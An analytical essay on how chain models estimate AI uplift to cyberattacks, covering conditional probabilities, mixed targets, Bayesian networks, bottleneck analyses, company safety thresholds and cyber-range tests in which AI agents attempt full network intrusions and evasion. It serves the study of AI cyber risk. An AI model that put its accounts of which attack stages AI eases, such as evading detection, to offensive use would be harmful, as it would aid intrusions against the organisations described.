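Suppose an attacker researches the target (stage 1) and separately prepares a tool (stage 2). Each succeeds half the time, independently of the other. The attack itself (stage 3) succeeds 80% of the time if the research succeeded and 20% of the time if it failed. The true chance that all three stages succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. But an expert who knows only that stage 2 succeeded should estimate 50% for stage 3, because the research will have failed in half of those cases. Multiplying that estimate by the chances for the first two stages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5,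 or 12.5%.

Murray and colleagues are right that an attempt with failed research ultimately counts as a failure. But the expert still has to average over such attempts when estimating stage 3, which lowers the estimate.

Assuming only that the previous tactic succeeded probably has a modest effect on the results. An expert who estimates the chance of getting data out of a network will naturally assume that the attacker is inside it. But the tactics in the calculation don't have to follow their order in the attack, and some can succeed without the one listed before them. The ransomware model lists Privilege Escalation, then Discovery, then Lateral Movement. An intruder can learn something about a network's layout without higher permissions, so an expert estimating Lateral Movement who assumes only successful Discovery might include intruders with ordinary accounts, who have a harder time moving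 on. Asking for the chance of success "given that everything so far has worked" would avoid this with no extra effort.

Software can build in the same assumption. *ThreatForest* (2026), a tool that uses AI agents to draw attack trees, gives each step a success probability and combines these along the tree with a "Markov rollup". In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the present state. Along a single branch, this assumption causes no error if each probability is for attackers who have already reached that step. But at an AND node, where two branches must both succeed, success on one doesn't require success on the other. If the same weakness in the target helps on both, multiplying their separate probabilities gives an answer that is too low.

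### Mixing weak and strong targets

Differences between targets can cause much larger errors. Suppose attackers try to get through five stages at 10,000 companies. Half the companies are weak, and attackers pass each stage there 90% of the time. The other half are strong, and attackers pass each stage 30% of the time. Within each group, the stages are independent.

| Stage | Weak companies where attackers pass | Strong companies where attackers pass | Success rate among attempts that reached the stage |
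|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 60% |
| 2 | 4,050 | 450 | 75% |
| 3 | 3,645 | 135 | 84% |
| 4 | 3,280 | 41 | 88% |
| 5 | 2,952 | 12 | 89% |

Attackers succeed at 2,964 companies, or 29.6%. Multiplying the five rates in the last column gives the same answer. Averaging over all companies instead gives 60% for every stage, halfway between 90% and 30%. That average is right for each stage taken alone, but multiplying the five averages together gives 7.8%, about a quarter of the correct figure.

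The conditional rates rise along the chain even though no stage is easier than another at any given company. The early stages stop most attempts on strong companies, so the later ones look easy. The rates can therefore mislead someone looking for the bottleneck. Perfecting either stage 1 or stage 5 alone would raise overall success to 33.2%, 1.12 times its original level, even though stage 1 has the lowest rate and an apparent headroom of 1.67, compared with 1.12 for stage 5. Perfecting stage 1 lets more attempts on strong companies through, but most of those then fail at stage 2 or 3.

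Besides understating how often attacks succeed, the averaged model can greatly overstate how much AI changes the success rate. Suppose AI doubles the success rate at each stage in strong companies, from 30% to 60%, and makes no difference in weak ones. The true overall success rate rises from 29.6% to 33.4%, an efficacy uplift of 1.13. In the averaged model, the success rate at each stage rises from 60% to 75% and the overall rate from 7.8% to 23.7%, an uplift of 3.05.

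The averaged model can also underestimate uplift. If AI instead makes every stage certain to succeed against weak companies and doesn't help against strong ones, the true success rate rises to 50.1%, which is 1.69 times the rate without AI, but the averaged model gives a ratio of only 1.49. The direction of the error depends on which targets AI makes easier.

Differences between attackers have the same effect as differences between targets. A skilled group is more likely to pass each stage, so the groups that remain late in the chain are mostly skilled. Each scenario in Murray and colleagues' models specifies the type of attacker and target, which removes some of this variation. But companies with 75 to 250 employees still differ a good deal, as the figure for multi-factor authentication suggests.

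Success at one stage can also mean that success at another is less likely. Suppose each company can afford either strong outer defences or strong inner ones, but not both. At half of them, attackers pass the first stage 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and at the other half the rates are reversed. Each stage averages 60%, so multiplying the averages gives 36%, but attackers pass both stages only 27% of the time at either kind of company. A break-in that alerts the defenders would have a similar effect.

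If we know only the average success rate at each stage, the overall success rate can be no higher than the lowest stage rate and no lower than 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that sum is more than 100%. In the small-company ransomware model, the nine baseline rates multiply to 6.4%. The lowest is 50%, and the failure rates add up to 225%, so if all nine were averages over every company, the true chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a figure several times higher than 6.4% would not be surprising if some companies are much weaker than others.

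### When an expert is wrong about every stage at once

So far, the companies have differed, but the probabilities for each kind of company have been known. Experts are also uncertain about those probabilities, and their errors at different stages tend to be correlated. Someone who underestimates AI's ability to exploit software will probably underestimate its ability to move through a network too.

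Suppose one expert thinks attackers with AI would pass each of five stages 60% of the time, and another thinks 80%. Overall success is 7.8% if the first is right and 32.8% if the second is. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is 20.3%, with an even chance of either result. But if a simulation picked one of the two experts at random for each stage, the average would be 16.8%, and a result as high as 32.8% would come up only once in 32 draws on average. Mixing the experts stage by stage makes the extreme results look much less likely than they would be if one expert were right about all five stages.

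Murray and colleagues avoid this by using only one expert's estimates in each run of their simulation, but they draw a value for each stage separately, which treats the errors in that expert's answers as unrelated. If the expert is unsure whether to answer 60% or 80% for all five stages, because all five depend on how good AI turns out to be, the resulting range will probably be too narrow. The procedure also can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, for instance because they have read the same few incident reports.

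Tying the estimates to benchmark scores helps with one source of dependence, which is uncertainty about how capable the AI is. A more capable AI will raise experts' estimates at many stages together. If the experts all assume that the AI can solve the same task, they no longer have to guess its capability. Benchmark scores don't address the mixed-targets problem, because companies still differ from one another.

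The other factors in the risk estimate can also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues point out that more people would probably attempt an attack with a higher chance of success, and that their models don't measure this connection. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 gangs and a 2% success rate and the other with 50 gangs and a 10% success rate. If every gang makes 100 attempts, 20 succeed in the first future and 500 in the second, for an average of 260. Multiplying the average number of gangs (30) by the average success rate (6%) and the 100 attempts gives only 180. Simulating the two futures separately would avoid this error.

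### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but bettors in prediction markets put his chances at about 75%.

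In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast as an example of the mistake of listing the stages an outcome requires, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a very small number. He argues that people who do this use unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones and overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make the product as low as they like. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of the argument, gives an example of an overlooked route. Silver's sixth stage proved unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates before the convention to avoid a fight there.

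Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they need conditional probabilities fail to adjust them enough. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes people's opinion of him less than watching it happen. In the mixed-targets example, an expert answering a questionnaire would have to raise the estimate from 60% at the first stage to 89% at the fifth, which is a big adjustment to make for a hypothetical attacker.

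Experts' reluctance to give extreme probabilities could matter just as much for intrusions. Suppose attackers pass each of nine stages 95% of the time, but a cautious expert estimates 85%. The true chance of overall success is 63%, but multiplying the expert's estimates gives 23%. The low estimates also exaggerate how much improvement is possible. Raising all nine stages to 100% would multiply the true chance of success by 1.6, but the expert's figure by 4.3.

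Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He agreed that it is hard to take imagined successes fully into account, and that this is a reason to trust such predictions less. He also admitted that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that together they came to 75%. But he defended the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and he thought this works much better than guessing the total. According to a comment reproduced under Yudkowsky's post, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, also used staged estimates all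 the time.

Two disputed examples can't show whether the method usually makes forecasts better or worse. Yudkowsky himself allows that a low initial probability for Trump may have been reasonable. And unlike most intrusion modellers, the businesses can count how many people reach each step, so their rates are automatically conditional on reaching that step.

Murray and colleagues guard against some of these errors when they choose their stages. For example, they avoid splitting a stage if choosing the parts would introduce more error than letting experts judge it as a whole. Splitting a stage shouldn't change the overall estimate, but it often could. If a stage succeeds 80% of the time and a modeller divides it into two equal parts, each part should get about 89%. If an expert gives each part 80% instead, the estimate for the whole stage falls to 64%.

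The opposite risk is leaving out a stage that can fail. If a model omits three necessary stages, each with an 80% chance of success, the attacker's true overall chance of success is only about half the model's estimate. A modeller who removes stages to avoid Yudkowsky's fallacy can therefore exaggerate the danger.

A model that omits some routes to success will instead underestimate the attacker's chances. Modellers can allow for this with a "leak" term, a small chance that the attack succeeds by an unlisted route. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. In the small-company model, adding an independent 2% leak would raise the chance of success from 6.4% to 8.3%. It would also reduce the uplift from AI that helped only with the listed stages. If such AI doubled the chance of success through those stages to 12.8%, the total would rise to 14.5%, which is 1.76 times the 8.3%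 chance without AI.

Listing too many routes can be as misleading as listing too many stages, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give an attacker a 65% chance of getting in. If the true chance for each is 2%, the total should be 18%. Routes also tend to fail together, so a second route is less likely to work where the first has failed. Suppose two routes each work 70% of the time at careless companies and 10% of the time at careful ones, with equal numbers of both. Each route works 40% of the time on average, and treating them as independent gives a 64% chance that at least one works. The true figure is 55%. In a chain, a shared weakness has the opposite effect, because it makes an attacker more likely to pass every stage.

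### Putting the shared cause into the model

If the stages depend on one another because they share a cause, a modeller can include that cause in the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as how convincing a scam email is, and arrows run from "parent" nodes to the "child" nodes they influence. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, and each child has a table of these probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

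The mixed-targets example needs one parent node, the company's security, which is weak or strong with equal probability. An arrow runs from this node to each of the five stages. Each stage's table gives a 90% chance of success against a weak company and 30% against a strong one. The network calculates overall success separately for each kind of company and averages the results, which gives the correct 29.6%. This takes 11 numbers instead of five, but none requires an expert to imagine a long series of earlier successes.

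The network's probabilities also change as evidence comes in, which Jackson and colleagues call belief updating. Before the attack there is a 50% chance that the company is weak. If the attacker passes the first stage, the chance rises to 75%, and after four stages it is about 99%. This is the adjustment that Yudkowsky thinks people fail to make. The network can also be used to infer the likely causes of an outcome.

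Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing. Their illustrative network models whether an employee opens a malicious email, based on the AI's command of language, the type of attacker, the credibility of the message and the quality of email filters. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. A network with arrows from AI capability to both the message and the filter could show a better model helping the attacker and the defender at once, which a chain of attack stages can't easily do.

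They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation (drawing many random values and collecting the results), which they say typically needs historical data. This overstates the difference between Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation, since Murray and colleagues combine the two using experts' estimates. Using a Bayesian network also doesn't by itself solve the problem of dependence between tactics. The arrows in Murray and colleagues' network link each tactic to a benchmark score and to the previous tactic, but they acknowledge that the network can't be used to work out the chance of success at one tactic given success at another. In their methodology paper, they describe adding attacker skill as a common parent, or using copulas, which are functions that link variables without changing their individual probabilities. They left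 such methods out of the cyber models for simplicity.

A more complete network would need more evidence than anyone has collected. Jackson and colleagues built only small "toy" networks, and they say filling in the nodes is probably the most laborious part. They suggest several tests for a finished network, such as whether it covers all the important variables and whether it predicts new incidents from earlier data. Until a network passes tests like these, its main benefit is showing readers which shared causes the modeller has included, so that they can argue about the ones left out.

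### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same problem in backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But a flood, a loss of power or a mistake by the same maintenance crew could disable both, which engineers call common-cause failure.

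They deal with it in two ways. If they can identify the shared cause, such as a common power supply, they put it in the fault tree as an event of its own. For the causes they can't list, they may use a simple correction, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all the components at once. If that share is 5%, both pumps fail together about six times in 10,000 attempts instead of once:

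0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

A third pump barely helps, because the shared causes keep the chance of total failure at about one in 2,000. If the pumps failed independently, a third would reduce that chance to one in a million.

A company's defences are like the pumps, because an intruder succeeds only if all of them fail. Their failures can also share a cause, such as an overworked security team, a single administrator account that controls everything, or a flaw in software that several defences rely on. Suppose that 5% of companies have a weakness that lets an attacker through every stage, and that the small-company model's 6.4% applies to the rest. The overall chance of success is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.064, or about 11%. Nearly half of that comes from those 5% of companies, where AI help at individual stages wouldn't raise the chance of success because attackers already get through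 every stage.

Engineers can estimate the shared portion from long records of equipment failures. There are no comparable records of how often a company's defences fail together, and, unlike with equipment failures, an attacker may be looking for the one fault that would disable them all. The 5% here is only an illustration, but assuming zero is also a guess.

### Checking a chain model

A reader can test a published chain without access to the experts or the code:

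- For each number, ask which attempts it describes. If it comes from a survey of all companies, or from a test that placed the attacker directly at that stage, it is probably not conditional on the earlier successes.
- Move a stage to a different place in the chain and ask whether its number should change. In the mixed-targets example, the same stage would have a rate of 60% in first place and 89% in fifth. A modeller who would use the same number in both places is treating the stages as independent.
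- Divide the targets into a weak half and a strong half with the same average at each stage, and calculate success separately for each. Then do this again with AI, first helping against the weak half and then against the strong half. If the uplift changes a lot, the published figure depends on an assumption about targets that the model may not mention.
- Combine two neighbouring stages and estimate the result directly. If it is well above the product of the two, the separate estimates are probably too cautious or not properly conditional.
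- Look for stages that could fail but aren't in the chain, and for routes that would make one of the listed stages unnecessary.
- See whether the simulation allows an expert to be wrong about all the stages together. If it draws every stage separately, the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the published one.
- Compare the product with a measured success rate for the whole attack, if there is one, after checking that both cover the same stages and the same kind of target.

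## How does the choice of bottleneck shape the result?

Even when every probability in a chain is sound, analysts use different tests to identify the bottleneck. Some choose the stage with the lowest chance of success. Others choose the stage that takes the most money or labour, or the one where defenders are most likely to stop the attack. Their choice affects what modellers ask experts, which abilities AI companies test and when the companies' safety rules take effect.

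### Several tests on one ransomware attack

Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small companies has enough detail to try several of these tests on the same attack.

Execution is the technical stage least likely to succeed, at 50%. But if success means getting money, the least likely step is the victim paying, at 30%.

Apart from wages, the gang's biggest expense is probably the share of each ransom it pays to the criminal operator who supplies the ransomware. That share is about 20%, or $110,000 of a typical $550,000 payment, while hardware and software cost only a few thousand dollars a month. Most of this spending falls under Resource Development in ATT&CK.

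On labour, the paper lists several time-consuming tasks but does not rank them. Someone has to sort through automated scan results to decide which companies are worth attacking. Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement need a person at the keyboard, whereas software can do most of the copying and encrypting of files. Ransom negotiations also take time. The experts at the workshop instead said that finding flaws and writing exploits took the longest.

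Those experts also described Privilege Escalation as having a high risk of detection. Resource Development is at the other extreme, because it happens outside the victim's network, where defenders can't interfere.

| Test | Stage it picks out |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance of technical success | Execution |
| Lowest chance of any kind | The victim's decision to pay |
| Most money | Resource Development |
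| Most labour | Choosing victims, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, or finding and exploiting flaws |
| Best chance for defenders to intervene | Privilege Escalation |

The tests relate to different parts of the risk estimate. Making Execution certain to succeed would double the gang's success rate. Saving labour on Lateral Movement wouldn't change the success rate but might let the gang attack more often. Free tools would probably change neither the success rate nor the number of attacks, since Murray and colleagues concluded that costs don't determine how many attacks the gang makes. The most expensive stage therefore hardly matters to this gang, though it might matter a great deal to a poorer group.

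### Stages that experts never estimated

When they build their models, Murray and colleagues look for bottlenecks mostly by the attacker's probability of success. They don't divide a tactic into separate techniques if attackers nearly always succeed at it, because the extra detail would hardly change the result. They also don't ask experts how AI would affect a stage if its baseline probability of success is at least 85%.

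This cut-off saves a lot of work. In the small-company ransomware model, it excludes four stages: Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Each stage has five benchmark tasks, so including these four would have added 20 questions to each expert's 50.

For a single stage the cut-off is reasonable, because perfecting a stage at 85% multiplies overall success by only 1.18. But perfecting all four excluded stages multiplies it by

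1 / (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85) = 1.71

For comparison, the simulated experts' most likely values for the five technical stages they estimated imply that the AI of October 2025 multiplies success by about 1.6. Both figures are calculated from the paper's stage values and don't appear in the paper itself. The cut-off therefore leaves out about as much possible improvement as the model estimates across those five stages.

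The comparison is between an upper limit and an estimate. AI might close only half of the gap to 100% at each of the four stages, which would multiply success by 1.32 and raise the total effect of AI from about 1.6 times to about 2.2 times. Even this could be too generous, because Collection sometimes fails when the company has encrypted its data, and AI would do little to change that. Murray and colleagues also doubted that language models could do much for Collection, Command and Control or Exfiltration. But Rodriguez and colleagues list real attempts to use AI to pick out sensitive documents from large collections and to automate the copying of data from hijacked email accounts. Some attackers evidently wanted help with these stages, though they may not have got much.

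The figure of 1.6 is also less reliable than it looks, because a product of most likely values is not the mean of the product. For Execution, the most likely value rises from 50% to 61% with the AI of October 2025, but the low end of the range falls from 20% to 10%, so the mean may have risen by less than the most likely value. Murray and colleagues calculate efficacy uplift by comparing means. They also find an improvement for this attack, but it need not be 1.6.

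A deeper problem is that the effect of the cut-off depends on how finely the modeller divides the attack. If the four excluded stages were a single stage called "find the data and get it out", its baseline would be 59%, far below the cut-off, and Execution would be the only technical stage with a lower probability. Conversely, if the modeller split Execution into five equal parts, each would have a probability of 87%, and the modeller would not ask the experts about any of them. One remedy would be to group the easy stages and ask about them together, which in this model would add five questions per expert instead of 20.

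The success rates for Reconnaissance and Resource Development stay at 100% because a gang that fails at them never attacks. The model of criminals who break in and sell the access also keeps them there because one round of research and preparation can serve thousands of emails, while the later stages happen separately at each target. The two kinds of activity therefore don't fit into one chain. Murray and colleagues want better preparation, like better evasion of defences, to raise the success rates at other stages.

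This advice can conflict with the 85% cut-off. For example, better preparation might give a gang software whose network traffic is harder to notice. The gain belongs under Command and Control, but that stage's 90% baseline is above the cut-off, so no expert estimates how AI would change it. An expert could count the gain under Execution instead, but only after realising that the questionnaire has no other place for it.

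### What Shapley attribution gives credit for

After making estimates with and without AI, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to work out how much each factor contributes to the change. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, so that one successful attack a year becomes six. If we apply the doubling first, it adds one success and the tripling then adds four. If we apply the tripling first, it adds two and the doubling then adds three. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so the doubling gets credit for two of the five extra successes and the tripling for three.

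Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the risk. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the order no longer matters and the calculation becomes very simple:

credit for a stage = ln(probability with AI / baseline probability)

They then divide each credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values to get percentages. A stage that AI makes harder gets a negative percentage. The method gives equal credit for equal proportional gains. It also avoids a problem with some other uses of Shapley values, in which a necessary factor gets too little credit because other factors share the credit.

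The table below applies the formula to the simulated experts' most likely values for small-company ransomware. Murray and colleagues use means, so their percentages differ.

| Stage | Gain with AI of October 2025 | Share of credit | Gain with both benchmarks saturated | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 1.10 | 20% | 1.28 | 33% |
| Execution | 1.22 | 41% | 1.20 | 25% |
| Privilege Escalation | 1.09 | 17% | 1.18 | 22% |
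| Lateral Movement | 1.08 | 16% | 1.09 | 12% |
| Impact | 1.03 | 6% | 1.05 | 7% |

The credit a stage gets depends on how much the experts expect AI to raise its success rate in relative terms, regardless of its difficulty. A rise from 2% to 4% counts the same as a rise from 45% to 90%. If AI can't help with the hardest stage at all, that stage gets no credit, even if it is the reason most attacks fail. The stages' shares of the credit also don't show the size of the overall effect, since they would add up to 100% even if AI had raised the overall success rate by only a hundredth.

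Across the nine models, Murray and colleagues find that Execution, Impact, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation influence the uplift more than other tactics. In the small-company model, these are exactly the five technical stages that experts estimated. The other tactics could have little or no influence in that model, because nobody had asked how AI would change them. The questions may have covered different stages in the other eight models, but a tactic at which attackers usually succeed will often have fallen above the cut-off. The finding therefore partly results from the modellers' earlier choice of bottlenecks.

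Murray and colleagues hope that defenders will use such results to set priorities. A high share of credit is a reason to examine a stage, but it doesn't show where a defence would work best. Halving the attacker's chance of success at any stage halves the overall chance of success, so a company with a fixed budget would also need to know which stage it can make harder for the least money.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

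Rodriguez and colleagues at Google argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make it cheap and easy to do what used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare skills. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take an expert months. They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They want to track how AI changes the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

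To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. They chose seven types of attack that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which tricks a website into running database commands
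- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about

The 12,000 attempts show where attackers thought AI might be useful, which is not necessarily where they were stuck.

The team therefore looked for bottlenecks separately, considering how much time, effort and knowledge each phase demands and how easily attackers can scale it up. They drew up a first list from Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks. For phishing, they named gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it to the victim. The Golden Gate Institute's analysis of targeted phishing also includes research on targets, but most of its other bottlenecks come after the attacker has got in. One reason is that the Google list ends with delivery, while the institute follows the attack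 until the criminals make money from it.

The team then checked its list by surveying ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts looked at 13 major attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. For each phase, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. Two experts independently estimated seven of the attacks. For the other six, a second expert commented on the first one's estimates. The team valued a year of work at $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

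| Phase of the kill chain | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on Objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and Control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Weaponization and Reconnaissance come first. They correspond roughly to ATT&CK's Resource Development and Reconnaissance, the two stages that Murray and colleagues give a probability of 100% in the small-company model. Both groups could be right, because a stage can be certain to succeed and still take most of the work. But an AI that halved the cost of preparation would affect the two analyses differently. In the Google analysis, it would have removed a large part of the cost of a typical major attack. In the small-company model, both probabilities would stay at 100%, and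 the result would change only if experts remembered to raise another estimate.

The survey's results also depend on the accounting method. With seven phases, an even split would give each about 14% of the resources, so all seven could count as bottlenecks under the 10% rule. Actions on Objectives has the highest average cost in dollars, at $525,000, compared with $206,700 for Weaponization. But without one espionage campaign, SolarWinds, the average for Actions on Objectives falls to $16,500.

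The experts were also estimating the effort needed to repeat attacks that had worked, so their figures may leave out the labour spent on failed attempts. Suppose each attempt to get into a network takes one day and one in ten succeeds, while the work inside takes five days and always succeeds. In a reconstruction of a successful attack, getting in accounts for a sixth of the labour. But attackers spend an average of ten days getting in for every five days inside, so getting in accounts for two thirds of their actual labour.

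### Can tests of presumed bottlenecks expose a wrong choice?

To measure how far AI could lower these costs, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests. The challenges were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each involved at least one skill that the team had linked to a bottleneck. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

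The AI solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had failed. The team concluded that AI at that time mostly offered attackers speed and scale. That result is now historical. In September 2026, OpenAI described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

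Gemini solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% of those in malware development, but only 11% of those in gathering information and 6% of those in exploiting flaws. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 (11 of 50 in total), so each is very imprecise. Rodriguez and colleagues write that operational security matters mainly in later phases such as Installation and Command and Control. In the survey, those two phases took the smallest shares of the resources.

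The AI did best at evading detection, which the survey had ranked as least costly. The team discovered this only because its first list of bottlenecks, based on incident records, had included evasion. If the team had chosen the challenges from the survey alone, it would have had little reason to test for it. Rodriguez and colleagues now say that tests of AI tend to neglect evasion and persistence.

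Even a complete set of such tests can't show whether a presumed bottleneck is real, because an AI would get the same scores either way. Testers might believe that a group of criminals is limited by the difficulty of writing exploits, when the real limit is finding buyers for stolen data. An AI that solves every exploit challenge would then look alarming, though the number of profitable thefts might not change. An AI that fails every exploit challenge but is very good at finding buyers would look harmless.

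Testers can guard against this by setting aside some challenges for stages they think are easy. They can also start some attempts beyond the presumed bottleneck. If those attempts don't succeed more often than attempts from the beginning, the skipped stage wasn't a probability bottleneck. To find a capacity bottleneck, testers would need records of how attackers spend their time, or at least a test long enough for a backlog to form at one stage.

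The choice also depends on the attacker the analyst has in mind. The Google survey was about a security expert of median skill at Google. But most company thresholds are about AI helping people with little skill, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers. A task that takes a Google expert an afternoon may be impossible for a novice. A list of bottlenecks based on how hard each stage is for experts could therefore omit the stages where AI would help novices most.

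### Bottlenecks in company safety rules

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the steps that most hinder attackers and focus on preventing their models from helping with those steps. It says critical bottlenecks can occur at any stage of the kill chain. In practice, companies' thresholds focus on a few abilities. Nearly every company treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major warning sign, and most include attacks that AI can carry out from start to finish. Meta also has a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale scams, which can succeed without a technical break-in.

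The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". According to the text quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

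The word "scaling" suggests a capacity bottleneck. A model that made each attack more likely to succeed without letting attackers carry out more of them would not obviously qualify. The second of the two ways also assumes that finding and exploiting flaws is a bottleneck, which is doubtful for some attackers. The ransomware gangs in Murray and colleagues' small-company model use flaws that are already public. They have little need for new ones, because criminal forums often have an exploit within a week of the fix, and as many as 10% of devices may still lack the fix four months later. The gangs might gain more from better exploitation, since the workshop experts thought that an AI capable of the hardest benchmark tasks could make initial access nearly certain.

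"Existing" is also ambiguous. If criminals can already use a freely available model to automate some task, a new model with the same ability doesn't remove an existing bottleneck. Yet Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's threshold as capability-based, because it depends on what a model can do, and note that it doesn't specify what to compare the model with. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. It doesn't mention bottlenecks, even though Google's researchers built their tests around them. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

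In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It described that level as the ability either to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. This description leaves out bottlenecks and doesn't quite match the original April wording. A model that gives people useful advice during a complex intrusion, but automates nothing, could meet the December description without clearly meeting the April one. A model that automates the exploitation of flaws in poorly defended systems might meet the April wording without clearly meeting the December one.

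OpenAI cited scores on a hacking exercise as evidence of rising capability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These scores show that AI can do more of the technical work, but they don't show whether that work was the bottleneck for attackers.

OpenAI later assessed several models at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities at first. It says models at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while models at Critical could introduce new ones, which may avoid the old bottleneck. A model meets the Critical threshold, which doesn't mention bottlenecks,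 if it can, largely by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack.

OpenAI can therefore apply its strictest rules without first deciding what limits attackers. It may sometimes restrict a model that would have changed little in practice. But to prove that a model had removed a bottleneck, it might have to wait until attacks had already increased.

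## Do tests of whole intrusions match the product of their stages?

Testers can also let an AI agent attempt a complete attack on a cyber range (a simulated network) and count how often it reaches the end. They then don't need experts to guess a probability for each stage, or to decide beforehand where the bottleneck is.

### The 32-step range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network and has produced results for several generations of models. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026) describes the range, where the attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control of the network. These steps are smaller than the stages of a chain model, so one stage, such as lateral movement, can take several steps. According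 to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, which it did in three runs out of ten. A newer version of the same model later finished six out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anterola and colleagues list the 22-step average beside the six finishes, but AISI published that average for the version that finished three times. An average of 22 is also more plausible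 with three finishes, since the other seven runs would have averaged nearly 18 steps. With six finishes, the other four would have averaged only seven.

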